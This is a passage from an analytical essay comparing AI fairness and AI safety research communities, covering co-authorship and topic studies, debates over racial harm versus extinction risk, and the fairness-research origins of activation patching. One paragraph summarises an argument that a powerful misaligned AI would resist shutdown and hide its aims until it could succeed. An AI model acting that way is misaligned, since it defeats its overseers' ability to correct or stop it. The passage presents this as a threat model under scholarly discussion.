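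Existing methods could supply the missing measurement. Researchers could find a sentiment direction from adjectives, as Tigges and colleagues did, and a group direction from the names in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's sentences. They would need to check each name and the commas and full stops after it, since a model may store the judgment at the punctuation. They could then swap only the sentiment component between two names and see whether the model's decision about the person changes.

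Even if the group averages were equal, individual names would still score differently. Ethnic group accounted for only 21% of the variation in Speer's GloVe scores. Hank scored 0.39 and Megan 2.16, though both were on the list of White names.

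## How separate the communities are and what has passed between them

People can read the same finding differently because they have different evidence, colleagues or values. Differences in evidence explain the least here, since fairness and alignment researchers seldom dispute each other's measurements. Both accept, for example, that word embeddings associate "nurse" with women. Colleagues and values matter more, but their effects are hard to separate because people who share a concern tend to end up with the same colleagues, conferences and funders.

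### How interpretability split

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the split between academic and alignment-linked interpretability partly to historical accident. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models. Researchers had begun to doubt the usual way of explaining these models, which was to highlight the pixels that mattered most to a model's answer, and Olah wanted a separate name for working out what a network computes by studying its weights. This was new in the study of images, but when the researchers doing it moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field where academics had spent about five years relating models' behaviour to neurons, layers and directions.

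Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risk, gave the newcomers millions in grants, and the MATS training programme brought in people from outside machine learning. Some alignment researchers argued against publishing their findings, for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. Academics had their own workshop and, from 2020, an interpretability track at the main language-processing conference. Many did not know that another community was growing on blogs and forums.

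In a public post in 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the academics' workshop, welcomed a new paper on controlling models' internal representations to improve "fairness & safety", but objected that it ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. The post tagged Andy Zou and Dan Hendrycks, so it was presumably about *Representation Engineering*. Other researchers made similar remarks. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again", and Shauli Ravfogel, who had led the work on removing gender by nullspace projection, said that another finding had already been published.

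This history explains why researchers repeated each other's work, but not why one person looks at a gender direction and asks who is harmed while another asks whether the same method would find deception. Explaining that difference requires comparing the fairness and alignment communities directly. Three recent studies have done so by counting papers, using the broader labels "AI ethics", which includes fairness, and "AI safety", which includes alignment.

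### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its matching keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. They classed authors the same way, using all of each author's papers.

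One study found that 83.1% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics. If the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors had paired up at random, the figure would have been about 51%.

But most of the authors in this analysis were on neither side. Roytburg and Miller included only people with at least two papers, and 51% of those were mixed. It matters a great deal how the calculation treated them. The researchers also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stayed within their side. For every collaboration across the divide, that makes

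0.735 / 0.265 = 2.77 within safety

0.682 / 0.318 = 2.14 within ethics

and an overall share of (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%. The published figures therefore fit a calculation with only two groups, which would mean that it either left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a side. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural*, argue that a simple division into ethics and safety is inaccurate, and the large mixed group supports them.

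The method also creates some of the separation, because it labels authors using the same papers that link them to each other. Two people who publish only together will always have the same label.

Roytburg and Miller conclude that a few well-connected people connect the two sides. The best-connected 1% of authors are on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so it mostly reflects how a few prolific authors connect any network of this kind. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other through five or fewer links, compared with 21.5% after shuffling. This gap is real but moderate, and as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, it doesn't measure who reads or cites whom.

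### Shared problems, little engagement

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines the topics of 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the two main ethics conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so the safety papers come from an earlier collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

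The risks and remedies coded from the titles and abstracts of ethics and safety papers overlapped a good deal. Both fields worry about unexplained models, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and undisclosed training data, and both try to learn what people value and build it into systems. On interpretability, ethics researchers tend to ask whether someone affected by an automated decision gets an explanation they can act on, while safety researchers ask whether an overseer can understand, monitor and control the system. Sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis appeared almost only in safety papers.

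Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, read the full papers and score each from 1 to 4 on how seriously the paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The 95.4% of papers that scored below 3 on both measures counted as "disengaged". Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 combined ideas without much engagement, 59 combined ideas and engaged seriously, and 32 mainly attacked the other side.

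The researchers define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to take up the tensions between the fields, but a low score can't show that anyone refused. A paper on a faster way to train sparse autoencoders would score low because ethics is outside its topic. The scores are also uncertain. On a sample of 272 papers, the researchers' own first ratings agreed only modestly with the model's (0.48 and 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their ratings.

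The 163 other papers mostly discuss values and governance and seldom contribute technical methods. Depending on the group, 3% to 10% of them propose work on transparency or interpretability as a remedy, compared with 19% of disengaged papers, although differences this small could be due to chance. So although both fields study how models work inside, they have seldom engaged with each other on the subject.

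### Race in safety papers

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) compared the harms discussed in AI safety and AI ethics papers. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers, while ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. They found that 11% of safety papers and 78% of ethics papers mention a harm that AI causes to people or social groups. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race, 6 of them only as a dataset attribute, and none names Black communities.

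The definitions produce part of this contrast. Each paper gets exactly one class, and "ethics" means research on harms to people and groups, so we would expect most ethics papers to mention a social harm. Catastrophic risk alone does not count as one, so a safety paper only about human extinction would count as mentioning none. Work on social bias in language models goes to ethics unless its main concern is the safety of advanced models, which keeps most of the papers that would mention race out of the safety class.

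Interpretability makes the problem worse. Silva and Oduro classify a paper as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent things, even if it studies a toy model and its author has never thought about catastrophic risk. These make up 761 of the 2,182 safety papers, and only 2% of them mention social harm. Without them, the share of safety papers that mention it would rise from 11% to about 16%. That is still far below 78%, so this rule doesn't account for most of the gap. But putting each paper in only one class hides the overlap between the fields. For example, a study that finds a gender direction in a language model is about both bias and representations.

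Researchers also differ on which papers count as safety research. Silva and Oduro checked 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, and put only 27% of them in their own safety class. They put most of the others under reliability or general machine learning. Agreement between the two studies was much higher for ethics, at 81%.

Silva and Oduro anticipated the objection about definitions and offered three measures that they say don't depend on how papers were classed as ethics or safety. One of these, how often safety papers mention race, plainly does. The other two depend on it less. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. And 139 of the 254 appeared at the three ethics conferences, where they made up about one paper in 12. At the four machine-learning conferences, which publish most of the safety research, papers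 that focus on race made up about one in 1,800. Silva and Oduro searched only the abstracts of papers they had already classed as ethics or safety, so they may have missed some work in which race was one test among several. Even so, few people who follow safety research at the machine-learning conferences will come across research on race.

The same study also compared the kinds of methods and evidence that papers use.

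| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The rule about interpretability partly explains the row on model internals. It affects the last three rows less. Those rows matter because showing that a direction harms anyone usually requires evidence about people or systems in use. Few fairness or safety papers have such evidence, and it is much rarer in the safety papers.

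### Whose harm is a catastrophe?

Silva and Oduro explain their results with an argument about values that draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter. She holds that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were humanity itself. On this account, Europeans defined Black and Indigenous people as less than human and used that definition to justify slavery and colonialism, and Western society still relies on it. Anti-Blackness is therefore already a catastrophe. Silva and Oduro argue that when a field sets out to protect humanity but leaves racism to others, its definition of safety determines "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias".

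Silva and Oduro point to the safety frameworks in which AI companies say when they would hold back a model. These frameworks mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people in housing, jobs or the courts, although Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover discrimination. Silva and Oduro also cite work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that traces the safety movement's ideas about intelligence to eugenics. That history might help explain which victims people who hold these ideas overlook, though it can't settle whether the ideas are true.

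In 2023 an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of language models. The critique's authors objected. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and companies do with automated systems. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the critique's authors, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

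The opposing argument starts from the scale of the risk. In May 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Häggström (2024) explains the reasoning behind this concern in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. People can build machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain power, perhaps soon. Such a machine may well have goals that don't match human values unless someone makes sure they do. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody can switch the machine off, so it would have a reason to resist control and to hide its aims until it was strong enough to succeed.

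If that is right, the harm would be irreversible as well as vast. A company can withdraw a biased hiring tool and compensate at least some of the people it rejected, but nobody would be left to put things right after an extinction. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter, said in an interview that Silva and Oduro quote that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". The argument also helps explain why alignment researchers want to detect deception before a model acts on it.

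These arguments conflict less than their tone suggests. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and also that the people working to prevent it neglect racism. Häggström's reasoning does not justify leaving discrimination out of a company's safety framework, and Wynter's critique does not show that advanced AI will stay under control. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known people to warn of extinction, has said that superhuman AI is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Silva and Oduro quote this as an example of the attitude they oppose, but they omit the end of the sentence, where Hinton adds that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently".

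The open conflict is mostly over attention and money. Häggström, who is mainly on the safety side, expected each camp to tell the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly counted 26 ethics papers attacking safety and 6 safety papers attacking ethics. Silva and Oduro would presumably answer that safety researchers have more money and political influence, and so less need to attack anyone.

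Some evidence suggests that talk of extinction does not crowd out concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments. According to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, and those who read dramatic warnings remained just as concerned about current problems. The experiments concern public opinion, but the critics also worry about grants, jobs and legislation. In research, Silva and Oduro's figures show that the number of ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 while safety research was growing rapidly, although ethics might have grown faster without the competition.

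Values divide the two readings most over how much weight to give a harm that is happening now against a larger one that may never happen, which no experiment can settle. A fairness researcher can accept every measurement alignment researchers make and still think it strange to work on a better classifier of nurses and professors while real screening tools reject applicants. Alignment researchers also overlooked methods that would have helped them, but that was a failure of institutions, which is easier to fix than a difference in values.

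### From "The nurse said that" to activation patching

Roytburg and Miller suggest that ethics researchers could use the mechanistic interpretability techniques "developed in AI safety" to audit models. One of the most common of those techniques appeared in a 2020 study of gender bias, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, in which Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues looked for the parts of a language model that make it associate nurses with women. Belinkov, who complained three years later about neglected precedents, was a co-author.

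Vig and colleagues could not tell from probes what information a model uses, so they borrowed a method from medical statistics. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect one through the aspirin, which statisticians call a mediator. The team treated each part of a model as a possible mediator between the prompt and the next word.

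Their measure of bias for a prompt was

y = (probability of "he") / (probability of "she")

for professions that people associate with women, and the reverse for the others. A value of 1 means no preference. They then replaced the profession with "man" (or "woman", for professions associated with men) and measured y again.

| Prompt | "he" | "she" | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
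| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect of the change is the proportional increase in y:

13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To find out how much of this passes through one neuron, they ran the model on both prompts, recorded the neuron's value each time, and then mixed the two runs.

| Effect | Word in the prompt | Value of the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Total | man | as for "man" |
| Direct | man | held as for "nurse" |
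| Indirect | nurse | set as for "man" |

In the last row, the prompt still contains "nurse", but one neuron has the value it would have if the prompt contained "man" instead. If this raises y from 0.14 to 0.28, the neuron's indirect effect is 0.28 / 0.14 − 1 = 1, meaning that changing this neuron alone doubles the odds of "he".

Vig and colleagues ran the test mainly on GPT-2, in several sizes, using 2,873 sentences that combined 17 templates with 169 professions from Bolukbasi and colleagues' list. The total effect averaged 112 in the small version and 225 in the largest, but only 0.12 in a version with random weights, so the models had learned the association in training. The neurons with the largest indirect effects were mostly in the word embeddings and the first layer.

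The attention-head tests compared the endings "was caring" and "was screaming" for sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she…". Changing 10 of the small model's 144 heads had the same effect as changing all of them, and the first six the search picked were in two neighbouring layers.

The total effect reflects ordinary grammar as well as stereotyping. If a model did not associate nurses with either gender, y would be 1 for the first prompt, but "The man said that" would still favour "he", and the total effect would be 13.1 / 1 − 1 = 12.1. Some of the neurons and heads may therefore matter mainly for grammar. Later work on stereotypes and facts in the same neurons had the same problem.

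Interpretability researchers now call the procedure in the last row activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of a model. The first run saves the activations from a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The second uses an altered prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the altered prompt but restores one component's activation from the first run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component probably matters for the answer. Zhang and Nanda measure how far the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" recovers, on a scale like the one Marks and Tegmark used for truth, where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete return to the clean answer.

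In Vig and colleagues' terms, "man" is the clean prompt, "nurse" is the altered one, and the effect is indirect.

The technique spread quickly. Researchers used it to find where models store facts and which circuits pick the right name in a sentence. In July 2026, *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* called it a standard tool and applied it to how models process computer code.

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda wrongly attributed activation patching to a paper from that year on how GPT models store facts. They credit Vig and colleagues and, independently, a 2020 paper by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. The mistake doesn't seem to have lasted. A year later, Nanda's paper with Zhang cited Vig and colleagues as the source, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) lists them first among those who used it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) cites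 both 2020 papers, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also credits Vig and colleagues.

Zhang and Nanda even recommended Vig and colleagues' earlier method, which swaps a key word in the prompt for a similar one. The 2022 paper on facts had instead added random noise to the key words. When Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods, noise made one group of layers look two to five times as important as swapping did. They suspected that noise pushes a model into states it never normally enters.

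Later work took up the original study's method more than its subject, gender bias. Zhang and Nanda's test cases are facts, names, arithmetic, number comparisons and Python code, none of which concerns bias. But Vig and colleagues had presented gender as a case study for a general method, much as Marks and colleagues later did with SHIFT. Vig and colleagues came from academic interpretability, which had drawn on fairness research without being part of it. They took their list of professions from one fairness study and their test sentences from others, called the gender disparity a representational harm, and reported separate results for "they", noting that their main measure assumed two genders.

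Researchers have since returned to questions of race with activation patching. Sun and colleagues used it in *Aligned but Blind* to test whether a model represented "black" as a colour, and Nguyen and Tan used it to swap only the race component between a model's activations for two applicants.

### Researchers who crossed over

Methods for removing a concept also have mixed origins, since Ravfogel developed LEACE with alignment-minded researchers at EleutherAI. Bolukbasi led the 2016 study of "programmer" and "homemaker", and later led a paper that Saphra and Wiegreffe cite as early evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. This is one of the reasons researchers use sparse autoencoders.

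Saphra and Wiegreffe see the old word-vector arithmetic of "king" minus "man" as a clear influence on steering. The gender direction came from the same arithmetic. Ravfogel has since moved from removing gender information to studying how models represent truth.
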